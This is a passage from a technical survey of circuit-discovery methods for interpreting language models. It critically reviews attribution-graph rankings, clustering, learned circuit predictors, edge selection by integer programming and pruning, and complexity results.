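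They then switched off the selected edges and compared the damage with that from switching off random sets of the same size. They used 100 prompts for each of two tasks in three small models. The tasks were the indirect-object task and induction (continuing a repeated pattern). On indirect-object sentences in GPT-2 small, removing about 195 selected edges lowered the logit difference by 5.30, while removing random edges lowered it by 0.13. On average, removing the selected edges did clearly more damage in all six combinations of model and task, but this didn't hold for every prompt. On induction in GPT-2 Medium, the selected edges did no more damage than random ones on 19 of the 100 prompts.

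The comparison overstates how good the ranking is. The method picks edges with high attention weights, so switching them off removes much more attention in total than switching off random edges. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that this explains part of the gap, and that they haven't measured how much. A fairer control would remove the same amount of attention elsewhere. The selected edges also often left out known heads from later layers, so a large drop doesn't mean they include the whole circuit.

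### Cancellation and causal effect

The main objection to influence rankings is that absolute values discard cancellation. Let every activation in the five-node example be 1, so that the weights are actual contributions, and make the edge from b to t negative. The output now receives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The influences don't change, because the absolute values are the same, but the effects of removing the nodes do:

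| Node | Influence | Change in t if removed |
|---|---|---|
| s | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| c | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| a | 0.63 | −0.63 |
| b | 0.37 | +0.23 |

Node s has the highest influence, but removing it has less effect than removing c or a. If the edge from b to t were −0.7, removing s would have no effect, but its influence would still be 1.

Keeping the signs creates other problems. In that last case, the contributions to t add up to zero, so they can't be divided by their total. A ranking by net effect would also put s last, although everything that reaches t comes from it. Using absolute values to decide what to keep is therefore reasonable, as long as researchers check the original signs when they interpret the graph. The ranking alone doesn't show whether a node supports the output or works against it.

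Cancellation can also happen before the ranking starts. Mazur and colleagues merge the copies of a feature at different positions by adding up signed weights, which they note can hide opposite effects. Haklay and colleagues found the same problem in circuits that don't distinguish token positions.

A high influence is only a prediction about the original model, which can be tested by intervening on the model. Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Influence correlated best with the size of the change, followed by the direct weight to the output and then the feature's activation. They also compared one feature's influence on another with how much removing the first changed the second's activation, and found a rank correlation of 0.72.

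This is decent evidence that influence picks out features that matter, but it doesn't test the signs of the effects, because the comparison used only their sizes. Some of the agreement is also almost guaranteed, because with the attention patterns held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the weights used to build the graph. The informative part of the test is whether effects continue as predicted over several steps.

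Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, compared influence with another way of choosing features. They edited a fact in Gemma-2 2B, for example moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and selected the features whose activity changed most between the graphs before and after the edit, weighted by the change in influence. They then changed the selected features in the unedited model, either to suppress the old answer or to produce the new one, and did the same with the same number of features chosen by influence alone.

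Single features rarely moved the output, because several features usually share one concept. When Friedman and Song intervened on the top 5% of features together, over up to 24 edits, the features that changed and the most influential ones suppressed the old answer about equally well, lowering its logit relative to the vocabulary average by 42.4 and 41.3. The features that changed raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the most influential ones. Friedman and Song also tried a stricter selection, keeping only features whose activity changed by more than 99% of the changes measured on prompts about unedited facts. The most influential features then suppressed the old answer more, by 35.3 compared with 24.8, but still raised the new answer less.

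These are very strong interventions. Friedman and Song multiplied the activations by a range of factors and reported the best result for each set of features. The test shows which features can control the answer, which is not quite the same as how much the model normally relies on them.

Mazur and colleagues tested whether features from the graph help override an image model's tendency to give objects their usual colour. Annotators judged the images without knowing which intervention had produced them. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features chosen for being active together with the target.

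## Clustering the graph and learning to predict circuits

The methods described so far score nodes, edges or paths individually, and most have to start again for each new behaviour. Researchers have tried to reduce this work by grouping related nodes, so that a search can discard a whole group at once, and by training a network on known circuits to predict new ones.

### Finding groups in a graph

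Modularity, written Q, measures how well a division into groups fits a graph. For a graph whose edges have no direction,

Q = the sum, over all groups, of [share of the edge weight inside the group − (share of all edge ends in the group)²]

The squared term is the share of edge weight expected inside the group if edges joined nodes at random and each node kept its total weight. Q is zero when the total share of weight inside the groups equals the share expected at random.

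Two triangles joined by a single edge form a graph with 7 edges and 14 edge ends. Each triangle contains 3 of the edges and 7 of the ends, so treating the triangles as groups gives a modularity of Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) ≈ 0.36. Putting all six nodes in one group gives 0.

Modularity scores a division, but something else has to find it. A common choice is spectral clustering, which starts from the normalised Laplacian,

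L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

where A is the matrix of edge weights and D is a diagonal matrix with each node's total weight. If the graph consists of k separate pieces, exactly k eigenvalues of L are zero, and their eigenvectors show which nodes belong to which piece. Weak links between the pieces raise all but one of these eigenvalues slightly above zero, but the eigenvectors still separate the groups. The method takes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, uses their entries as coordinates for the nodes, and groups nodes that are close together.

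For the two triangles, the eigenvalues start at 0 and 0.20 and then jump to 1.17, which suggests two groups. The eigenvector for 0.20 has entries of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.32 in one triangle and the same numbers with minus signs in the other.

These formulas assume that edges have no direction and no negative weights. Edges in an attribution graph have a direction and can have negative weights, so researchers have to discard the directions and signs first or use a variant that keeps them. Discarding the signs hides cancellation, as it does in influence rankings.

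### Searching a hierarchy of clusters

Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, use spectral clustering to narrow the search for a circuit. Their method, Hierarchical Attribution Graph Decomposition (HAGD), works as follows:

1. Train sparse features that reconstruct the model's state at each layer and predict the features at the next. Uddin and colleagues call this a cross-layer transcoder, but it is closer to a sparse autoencoder.
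2. Build an attribution graph. The weight of an edge from feature i to feature j in the next layer is the activation of i times the derivative of j with respect to i.
3. Cluster the features into supernodes, then cluster the supernodes, and repeat until only a coarse graph remains.
4. Search from the coarse graph down to the fine one. A graph neural network predicts which supernodes belong to the circuit, and the search looks inside only those.
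5. Ablate the features of the proposed circuit one at a time and drop those that barely affect the loss. Then divide the accuracy of the circuit alone by the accuracy of the full model, a ratio called preservation.

A graph neural network gives each node a vector and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of neighbouring nodes, a process called message passing. HAGD's network learns from circuits found by exhaustive searches of small models or identified by human annotators.

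The table gives results for two language tasks. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two options fits a gap in a sentence, and in HellaSwag, it chooses which of four endings best continues a passage.

| Task | Model | Nodes | Edges | Preservation | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | GPT-2 Large | 312 | 4,521 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| WinoGrande | Pythia-2.8B | 423 | 7,834 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
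| WinoGrande | Llama-7B | 487 | 9,123 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| HellaSwag | GPT-2 Large | 456 | 8,912 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| HellaSwag | Pythia-2.8B | 612 | 14,234 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| HellaSwag | Llama-7B | 734 | 18,456 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

On both tasks, larger models have larger circuits that preserve less of the full model's accuracy. Uddin and colleagues call a circuit sufficient if its preservation is above 0.9, and none of these six circuits meets that threshold. Preservation also isn't corrected for guessing. If the full model gets 60% of WinoGrande questions right, a circuit that picks answers at random gets about 50% right, so its preservation is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

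The paper defines modularity in its table column as the edge weight inside clusters divided by the edge weight between them, which is different from the standard modularity score Q. Taken literally, a value of 0.65 means that more weight lies between the clusters than inside them, so the circuit would not be very modular.

The circuits also leave out attention patterns, which Uddin and colleagues consider a critical gap for tasks that depend on what a word refers to, such as WinoGrande. Preservation was higher on modular arithmetic, which has a clean mathematical solution, at 0.97 for a 49-node circuit in GPT-2 small and 0.82 for a 347-node circuit in Llama-70B. The larger circuit has 8,923 edges, and Uddin and colleagues admit that this may be more than a person can interpret.

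The paper's main claim is that, for a graph with n nodes, the hierarchy reduces the computation from O(2ⁿ), which doubles with every extra node, to O(n² log n), which grows slightly faster than n². But 2ⁿ is what it takes to test every possible subgraph, which the usual methods also avoid. Even ACDC needs only about n² tests, and EAP needs much less computation. The proof of the new bound also covers only the search, not the clustering and training that come before it.

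The paper's ablation suggests that the hierarchy saves much less time than replacing an exponential search would. Without the hierarchy, the method ran at 0.3 times the speed (the column is labelled "time", but the discussion makes sense only if it means speed), whereas an exponential search would never have finished. Preservation fell from 0.91 to 0.89 on arithmetic and from 0.85 to 0.81 on factual questions.

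Some of the paper's other figures are hard to believe. It reports that an exhaustive search of GPT-2 small took four hours and found a circuit of 47 nodes. Those 47 nodes alone have about 140 trillion subsets, so the search would have had to test nearly 10 billion a second. The paper also reports an overlap of 0.82 between the arithmetic circuits of Llama-7B and Llama-70B, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit. The circuits have 3,412 and 8,923 edges, so the overlap can't exceed 0.38 unless the matching treats several edges of the larger circuit as one. Until someone reproduces the results, HAGD is better treated as a proposal than as evidence that clustering works on large models.

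### Why graph measures need a null model

Even when Q is calculated correctly, a graph without meaningful groups can have a high Q. Suppose 100 nodes form a ring and each connects only to its two neighbours. Cutting the ring into ten equal arcs gives Q = 10 × (9/100 − (1/10)²) = 0.8, although the arcs could start at any node and give the same Q. A graph whose edges join only neighbouring layers, like the one in HAGD, has some of the same chain-like structure, so clusters of consecutive layers could have a high Q whatever the model has learned.

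The usual remedy is a null model, a set of randomised graphs that share the basic properties of the real one. Researchers calculate the same measure on these graphs and check whether the real graph's value is unusual. *A Path Already Walked*, a position paper on borrowing methods from brain-network research, argues that a null model for a transformer should preserve its architecture, connection density, number of connections at each node, and layer order. For modularity, it adds that the groups should match functions that researchers have labelled independently, such as copying. These are reasonable standards for experimental studies, though the paper reports no experiments itself.

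Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, measured modularity and global efficiency in three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Global efficiency is high when short paths connect most pairs of nodes:

global efficiency = the average, over all pairs of nodes, of 1 / (length of the shortest path between them)

Here a strong edge counts as a short distance. The nodes were attention heads, and the edges were statistical associations between them rather than connections in the computation graph. While the models solved ten school mathematics problems, the researchers recorded the size of each head's output at every generated token. For each pair of heads, they then estimated two kinds of information that carried over from one token to the next: synergy, which is available only from the two heads together, and redundancy, which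 either head provides alone. This gave two graphs for each model.

The synergy graphs tended to have higher global efficiency and the redundancy graphs higher modularity, although the difference was less clear in Gemma. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in every model it examined. An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' paper presented the pattern as a close similarity to the human brain. The current version no longer makes this claim and treats the graph measures only as supporting evidence, because they depend on how the researchers built the graphs.

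That caution is justified. Doubling every weight in a graph halves the distances and doubles the global efficiency, but leaves the modularity unchanged. Zhang and colleagues normalised both graphs in the same way, which helps, but they didn't compare them with randomised graphs, so the difference might come from how the weights are distributed rather than how the heads are organised.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a different control, networks with random, untrained weights. These networks lack the highly synergistic group of heads, so the group depends on training and not just on the architecture. This doesn't show that the trained graph is more efficient or modular than a random graph with similar weights.

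Zhang and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from ablation. Removing the heads with the most synergy relative to redundancy reduced accuracy on the mathematics problems faster than removing random heads. This supports the scores for individual heads, regardless of the graph's structure.

### Learning from models with known circuits

A graph neural network can also predict a circuit directly. Tan and colleagues argue that it suits the task because the effect of one edge can depend on other edges entering the same component. Their method, Graph Circuit Learning, trains one network on many models and tasks, then applies it to new ones.

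The method first converts the computation graph into its line graph, in which each edge becomes a node. An arrow joins two of these nodes if the first edge ends at the component where the second begins. For example, the path from head A to head B to the output has two edges, A→B and B→output, which become two nodes joined by an arrow. Finding the circuit then means deciding which nodes to keep.

Each node starts with six vectors: the sending component's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, the signals that arrive at the receiving component on each prompt, the gradient at the receiving component, and the same gradient translated back to the sender. Because the vectors differ in length from model to model, the network converts them to a fixed length. The nodes then exchange messages with their neighbours in both directions. Finally, the network combines the results over token positions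 and prompt pairs and scores each edge.

The case that motivates the method is two edges that enter the same component. These edges aren't neighbours in the line graph, so they can exchange information only indirectly, for example through an edge that leaves that component.

Training requires circuits known to be correct, and nobody can supply these for ordinary language models. Tan and colleagues mostly used InterpBench, a collection of small semi-synthetic transformers. Each one starts as a short program in a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A compiler turns the program into weights, so the circuit is known by construction. Further training then produces a new transformer that performs the same computation with the same circuit, but with weights more like those of an ordinary trained model.

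Of the 84 InterpBench cases that Tan and colleagues considered, 48 had the same circuit as another case. They tried to make 30 more, but only 8 were usable, mainly because the trained transformers often failed to reproduce their programs. They ended up with 25 cases for training and choosing settings, and 16 for the final test. They kept closely related programs and circuits from appearing in both sets.

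They scored the results by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen circuit edge higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Median AUROC on the 16 test cases |
|---|---|
| Graph Circuit Learning | 0.946 |
| The same without message passing | 0.926 |
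| Adapted PGExplainer | 0.950 |

Message passing adds 0.02, which is small compared with the variation between cases (the middle half ranged from 0.841 to 0.980). Most of the performance seems to come from the six vectors, which include everything needed to calculate an EAP score and so give the network a strong starting point even without messages.

PGExplainer explains the predictions of graph neural networks. In Tan and colleagues' version, a small network learns which edges to keep so that the transformer's output stays the same when the other edges carry corrupted signals. Training it doesn't require known circuits, but researchers have to repeat the training for each case. Graph Circuit Learning trains across cases and did about as well, so this broader training hasn't yet made predictions more accurate, though it could avoid a new search each time.

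Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to semi-synthetic models, which have much smaller graphs than large pretrained models and lack their normalisation steps. The largest test graph has 1,520 edges and the largest training graph has 262, compared with 32,491 for GPT-2 small. The line graph grows even faster. Under the same counting convention, it would have about 4 million arrows for GPT-2 small and 1.5 billion for Llama-3.1 8B.

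A high AUROC is also less useful in a large graph. In GPT-2 small, a score of 0.946 would mean that an average circuit edge ranks below about 5% of the edges outside the circuit, or roughly 1,700 edges. If the circuit has only a few hundred edges, most of the top-ranked edges could be outside it.

### Transferring circuits to a larger model

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, work with ordinary pretrained models and need no known circuits. They score the heads and MLP blocks of a small model, then learn a matrix W that converts these scores into scores for a larger model:

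predicted scores = small model's scores × W

A sigmoid function turns each predicted score into a number m between 0 and 1, which controls how much of the component's clean signal to restore in a run on the corrupted prompt.

Training adjusts W to keep the larger model's predictions close to those on the clean prompt, and penalizes the average m so that W doesn't keep every component. W connects the 528 components of the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to the 700 components of the 3-billion-parameter one.

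To test a ranking, the researchers keep more and more of the top components and measure the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better, and a random W scores about 0.25. The table compares transferred scores with scores computed directly on the larger model with a version of integrated gradients, on a multiple-choice task. The last column subtracts the random score from both before dividing.

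| Models | Transferred | Direct | Reported recovery | Recovery above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103.3% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50.0% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 44.7% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 27.8% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 32.7% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29.1% | 6% |

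The reported ratios make transfer look better than it is, because even a random W achieves about a quarter of the direct score on the 8B model. The transferred scores are also the best of up to three training setups, one of which trained W on the same task. The result for the 3B Llama model is excellent because direct scoring does much worse there than on the 8B model, so it is easier to match. The transferred circuits do about equally well on both models.

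There is still some real transfer between the Llama models. When Shao and colleagues trained W for each task on the other five, the 3B circuits averaged 0.44 over the six tasks, compared with 0.38 for direct scoring. Shuffling the small model's scores before applying W reduced the multiple-choice result from 0.48 to 0.27, so the predictions depend on which components were important in the small model. On an easy science test, though, the shuffled scores reached 0.40, compared with 0.47 without shuffling. There, W seems to have mostly learned which parts of the larger model are generally useful.

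Transfer may not save compute either. Training W to predict a circuit for an unseen task took about 31,000 to 65,000 examples from the other tasks, and each example required running the larger model. Direct scoring with gradients needs only a few passes per prompt pair, so transfer uses less compute only if researchers reuse the same W for many tasks.

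## Choosing which subgraph to keep

A list of scores is not yet a circuit. Researchers still have to decide how many edges to keep and which ones, and the edges with the highest scores aren't always the best choice. Ideally they would find the smallest subgraph that is faithful enough:

minimise |C|, subject to faithfulness of C ≥ threshold

where |C| is the number of edges in circuit C. Bhaskar and colleagues fix the size instead and minimise the error:

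minimise the average of D(full model, C), subject to |C| ≤ k

Here D is usually the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, averaged over prompt pairs. There are far too many subgraphs to compare, so most researchers instead treat the edge scores as if they could be added up and look for a selection of edges with a high total.

### From a ranking to a connected circuit

The simplest rule, top-k selection, keeps the k edges with the highest scores. It ignores how the edges connect. Suppose a graph has an input s, an output t, three nodes between them, and five edges with these scores: s→a 0.9, a→c 0.8, b→t 0.6, s→b 0.5 and c→t 0.2. With a budget of three edges, three ways of selecting give three different results:

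| Method | Edges selected | Left after removing dead ends | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | s→a, a→c, b→t | nothing | 0 |
| Greedy, from the output | b→t, s→b, c→t | s→b→t | 1.1 |
| Best connected selection | s→a, a→c, c→t | s→a→c→t | 1.9 |

Top-k leaves c with no route to the output, so the edges from s to a and from a to c have no effect. It also leaves b with only corrupted inputs, so b computes its corrupted output, and keeping the edge from b to t has the same effect as removing it. For the same reasons, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty once Hanna and colleagues removed the dead ends.

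Hanna and colleagues' greedy procedure avoids most of this waste. It starts with the output node and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. At the end, it removes any node that isn't on a path from input to output. But it chooses each edge by that edge's score alone, without considering the edges upstream. In the example, it adds c→t last because c→t scores only 0.2, even though the two highest-scoring edges in the graph are upstream of it.

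Edges can be ranked by signed or absolute score. In this section, a positive score means that an edge helps the right answer. Ranking by signed score selects helpful edges first, so the circuit can favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Ranking by absolute score also keeps edges that work against the right answer, such as those from heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small. A circuit needs these edges to behave like the whole model.

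Binary search can choose the number of edges. It tests the top half of the ranking, then tries fewer edges if that circuit is faithful and more if it isn't. This takes about 15 tests for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and 21 for the 1.6 million of Llama-3.1 8B. The search ends at a size k where the top k edges pass the faithfulness test and the top k − 1 fail. A smaller circuit might still pass, because adding edges can make a circuit less faithful.

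### Edges with unstable signs

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered circuit-finding methods. The benchmark has two scores, each covering many circuit sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do better at the task. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is zero when circuits match the full model.

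Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored edges with EAP-IG and worked only on how to select among them. They first checked whether the scores were stable across ten samples of the training data. In GPT-2 small on indirect-object sentences, 9.1% of edges had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others, compared with 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

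To filter these edges out, the researchers used bootstrapping. They drew ten new datasets from the training prompts, with replacement, scored every edge on each one, and calculated an interval for the average:

mean ± 1.96 × standard deviation / √10

An edge was kept only if its whole interval was on one side of a threshold. For example, if the threshold is zero, an edge with a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.05 is kept because its interval runs from 0.009 to 0.071.

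This interval is too narrow because the standard deviation across bootstrap samples already estimates the uncertainty in the average. Dividing it by √10 understates that uncertainty by a factor of about three. The standard calculation gives −0.058 to 0.138, which includes zero. With enough resampling, the published formula would filter out almost no unstable edges.

On the validation data, bootstrapping alone improved CPR in all six combinations of model and task, but its effect on CMD was inconsistent. CMD fell from 0.056 to 0.035 for Gemma-2 on indirect-object sentences, but rose from 0.025 to 0.285 for Qwen-2.5 on the same task.

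For CMD, the team also found that ranking by absolute score can select too many harmful edges, so they reserved a fixed share of the circuit for helpful edges. With a budget of 100 edges and a share of 0.6, the method takes the 60 edges with the highest positive scores, then fills the other 40 places by absolute score. The best share varied between models and tasks, so they chose it separately for each.

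### Selection as an integer program

Nikankin and colleagues also replaced the greedy procedure with integer linear programming, which finds the best solution to a problem made of linear formulas and yes-or-no choices. Let x(e) be 1 if edge e is in the circuit and 0 if not, let y(v) say the same for node v, and let a(e) be the edge's score. The program is

maximise the sum, over all edges, of a(e) × x(e)

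subject to these constraints:

- The circuit has at most k edges.
- It contains the input and the output, so y(s) = y(t) = 1.
- An edge from u to v can be in the circuit only if both nodes are: x(u→v) ≤ y(u) and x(u→v) ≤ y(v).
- Every selected node except the output has at least one selected edge leaving it.
- Every selected node except the input has at least one selected edge entering it.
- If the researchers set a share p of positive edges, at least p × k selected edges have positive scores.

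The two connection rules are enough to put every selected node on a path from input to output. Because the graph has no cycles, a walk backwards from a selected node must end at the input, and a walk forwards must end at the output. In the five-edge example, the program finds the path through a and c that the greedy procedure misses.

On the test data, integer programming with a share of positive edges beat greedy selection on CMD in four of six comparisons, and integer programming with bootstrapping beat it on CPR, also in four of six. Most of the gains were small. For GPT-2 small on indirect-object sentences, for example, CMD fell from 0.031 to 0.029. The largest gain was for Qwen-2.5 on the same task, where CPR rose from 2.27 to 2.51. Integer programs also become slow to solve when a graph has many edges.

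The tests of a minimum share of positive edges gave puzzling results. Minimums of 60% to 90% produced exactly the same distances as no minimum, but a minimum of 30% changed five of the six distances. Any circuit that meets a stricter minimum also meets a looser one, so the researchers may have run a different program from the one they published.

In early experiments, the integer program reached much higher total scores than the greedy procedure, but this barely improved faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores are the weak point. Better scores for single edges might not be enough, though, because the objective adds them up. If either of two edges is sufficient on its own, as in an OR gate, no pair of fixed scores gives the right total both when the circuit keeps one edge and when it keeps the two together.

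### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, gives every edge a mask between 0 (corrupted signal) and 1 (clean signal) instead of ranking the edges first. It trains all the masks together by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed. Since the masks change together, the gradient for one edge depends on which others are currently present.

The loss has one part for faithfulness and one for size:

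loss = KL divergence + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Here s is the current sparsity, the share of edges removed, and t is the target. Training adjusts the masks to reduce the loss and adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to increase it, which raises the penalty for as long as the circuit is too large. The target starts at zero and rises gradually over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Its final value can be as high as 1.1, which is impossible to reach but keeps pushing the masks towards zero.

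In the end every edge has to be either in or out, but gradient descent needs masks that can change smoothly. The researchers therefore draw each mask at random from a distribution with one trainable number per edge, log α:

1. Draw u evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute r = sigmoid(⅔ × log(u / (1 − u)) + log α).
3. Stretch the result to 1.2r − 0.1, which lies between −0.1 and 1.1.
4. Replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

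The stretch matters because a sigmoid alone never reaches 0 or 1. With log α = 3 and u = 0.5, r is 0.95, the stretched value is 1.04, and the mask is exactly 1. With log α = −3 and the same u, the mask is exactly 0.

After training, some masks still have values between 0 and 1. The method uses the average of all the masks as the share of edges to keep, then finds the cutoff that keeps that share by binary search. The cutoff usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8. High sparsity was hard to reach with edge masks alone, so each node also has a mask that can remove all its outgoing edges at once.

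The table compares three methods on indirect-object sentences with 30 templates. Each circuit leaves out about 96.6% of the edges in GPT-2 small. The KL divergence is from the full model, so lower is better. Choosing between the two names at random would give about 0.69.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | |
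| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Edge Pruning's time hardly changes because the number of training steps is fixed, whereas EAP processes every example. Edge Pruning has some advantage in this comparison because it minimises KL divergence directly, which EAP can't do. The comparison also leaves out EAP-IG. The three methods were much closer on a version with a single template.

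Edge Pruning's main drawback is its memory use, because it has to keep every earlier output separate. By the last step of GPT-2 small, it stores 157 vectors per position instead of one. Each run on the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama used 32 H100 GPUs for about 35 hours.

### Scoring first and pruning second

A scoring method that takes little compute can reduce the work of mask training. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) used EAP with a deliberately low cutoff to discard clearly unimportant edges, then ran Edge Pruning on the rest. They also used the EAP scores to set the starting values of the masks.

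On indirect-object sentences in GPT-2 small, with about 94% of edges removed, the combined method took 1,579 seconds, 46% less than the 2,921 seconds for Edge Pruning alone. The circuits were about equally faithful, with KL divergences of 0.188 and 0.190. EAP took only 4 seconds, but its circuit had a lower logit difference, 3.13 compared with 3.42 for the combined method. It also left out some of the S-inhibition heads, which have low individual EAP scores but which the combined method kept.

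Gu and colleagues tested only this task and this model, and they didn't tune the cutoff. The pruning stage also can't restore edges that the filter removes, such as both edges of an OR gate.

A warm start avoids that risk because it sets the starting values without removing any edges. Mondorf and colleagues, another team in the 2025 competition, started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores. They also averaged the scores of three gradient methods (EAP and two versions of EAP-IG), then averaged those three with the warm-started masks. The table gives the CPR that Arad and colleagues report on private test data.

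| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Average of three gradient methods | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Edge Pruning, warm start | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Average of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Nikankin and colleagues' selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |

Averaging all four did best or tied for best in each column, but the team submitted results only for the two smallest models in the benchmark. The gains on CMD were much smaller, partly because EAP-IG's CMD was already close to zero. Nikankin and colleagues also submitted results for Llama-3.1 8B, the largest model, where their CMD on multiple-choice questions was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG with ordinary selection.

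### Circuits from correlations

All these methods run the model with changed signals or calculate gradients. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, do neither. Their method, CircuitLasso, which they published in June 2026, records activations on ordinary runs and looks for components whose activations predict those of later components. It finds a matrix A that minimises

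‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ × the sum of the absolute values in A

where X holds the activation of every component on every prompt. The first term measures how badly each component's activation fits a weighted sum of the others. The second pushes most weights to exactly zero, and each remaining weight becomes an edge. The method allows edges only from earlier to later parts of the model, so the result has no cycles.

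The method assumes that a linear formula is good enough to show which components are connected. Yin and colleagues describe A as a simplified stand-in for the model's nonlinear computation and warn against reading the weights as causal effects. They also average activations over all the tokens in a prompt, which discards information about position.

A correlation can also produce an edge that the model doesn't use. In GPT-2 small, one circuit connects a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self". The researchers who found it call this connection spurious and suspect that the two features often occur in the same sentences.

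The researchers tested CircuitLasso's accuracy on 16 small transformers from InterpBench whose circuits are known, plus the collection's indirect-object model. CircuitLasso took an average of 16.3 seconds per case, compared with 49.1 for EAP-IG. It made 3.16 errors per circuit, counting both missing and extra edges, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG. They describe CircuitLasso as equally accurate and faster.

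That description is fair, but both methods have low accuracy. The 16 known circuits have only 3.3 edges on average, so a method that returned no edges would average 3.3 errors per case. CircuitLasso made about 2.35 errors per case and EAP-IG about 2.19. On average, CircuitLasso found 40% of the true edges in each case, and EAP-IG found 49%.

The speed matters more for sparse autoencoder features, which are too numerous for most other methods. In GPT-2 small, each layer had 32,768 features, so one pair of layers had about a billion possible edges. The largest model in the study was Gemma-2 9B, but the researchers only used it to select features from a single layer that predict a person's profession from a biography. That took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for a method based on interventions.

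The CircuitLasso paper tested faithfulness only on GPT-2 small, with a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. Removing features from the model gave results similar to those of the intervention-based method. The edges were removed from the regression, not from GPT-2, so that test shows which edges matter to the regression's predictions rather than to GPT-2's. The paper didn't compare CircuitLasso with Edge Pruning.

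### Why the best circuit is hard to find

All of these methods look for a good circuit rather than the best one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that this is unavoidable in general if some widely held assumptions in computer science are true. They studied multilayer perceptrons, with each neuron as a node. They counted a circuit as faithful if, with all other neurons set to zero, it gives exactly the same output as the full network.

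| Problem | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a faithful circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons that produce a chosen output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Count the faithful circuits of at most u neurons | #P-complete | #P-hard |
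| Find a quasi-minimal faithful circuit | solvable in polynomial time | open |

A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but every known way of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ are thought to be harder still. For circuit problems in this class, even checking a proposed circuit means showing that it matches the network on every possible input. A test set covers only some of those inputs, which is one reason a circuit can look faithful on the test set and fail elsewhere.

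Finding a small faithful circuit is hard even if the network has few layers or the circuit has few neurons. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out efficient methods that always get within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, or that can get within whatever percentage of its size we choose. This doesn't by itself rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times the smallest size.

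The last row of the table is encouraging because binary search over a ranking finds a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit is faithful and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it, though it may also contain many that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC also finds quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why its results are sometimes useful but vary so much between tasks.

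These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The proofs are relevant to neuron-level circuits in language models, but searching a graph of attention heads and whole MLP blocks is a different and much smaller problem.

### Guarantees for small networks

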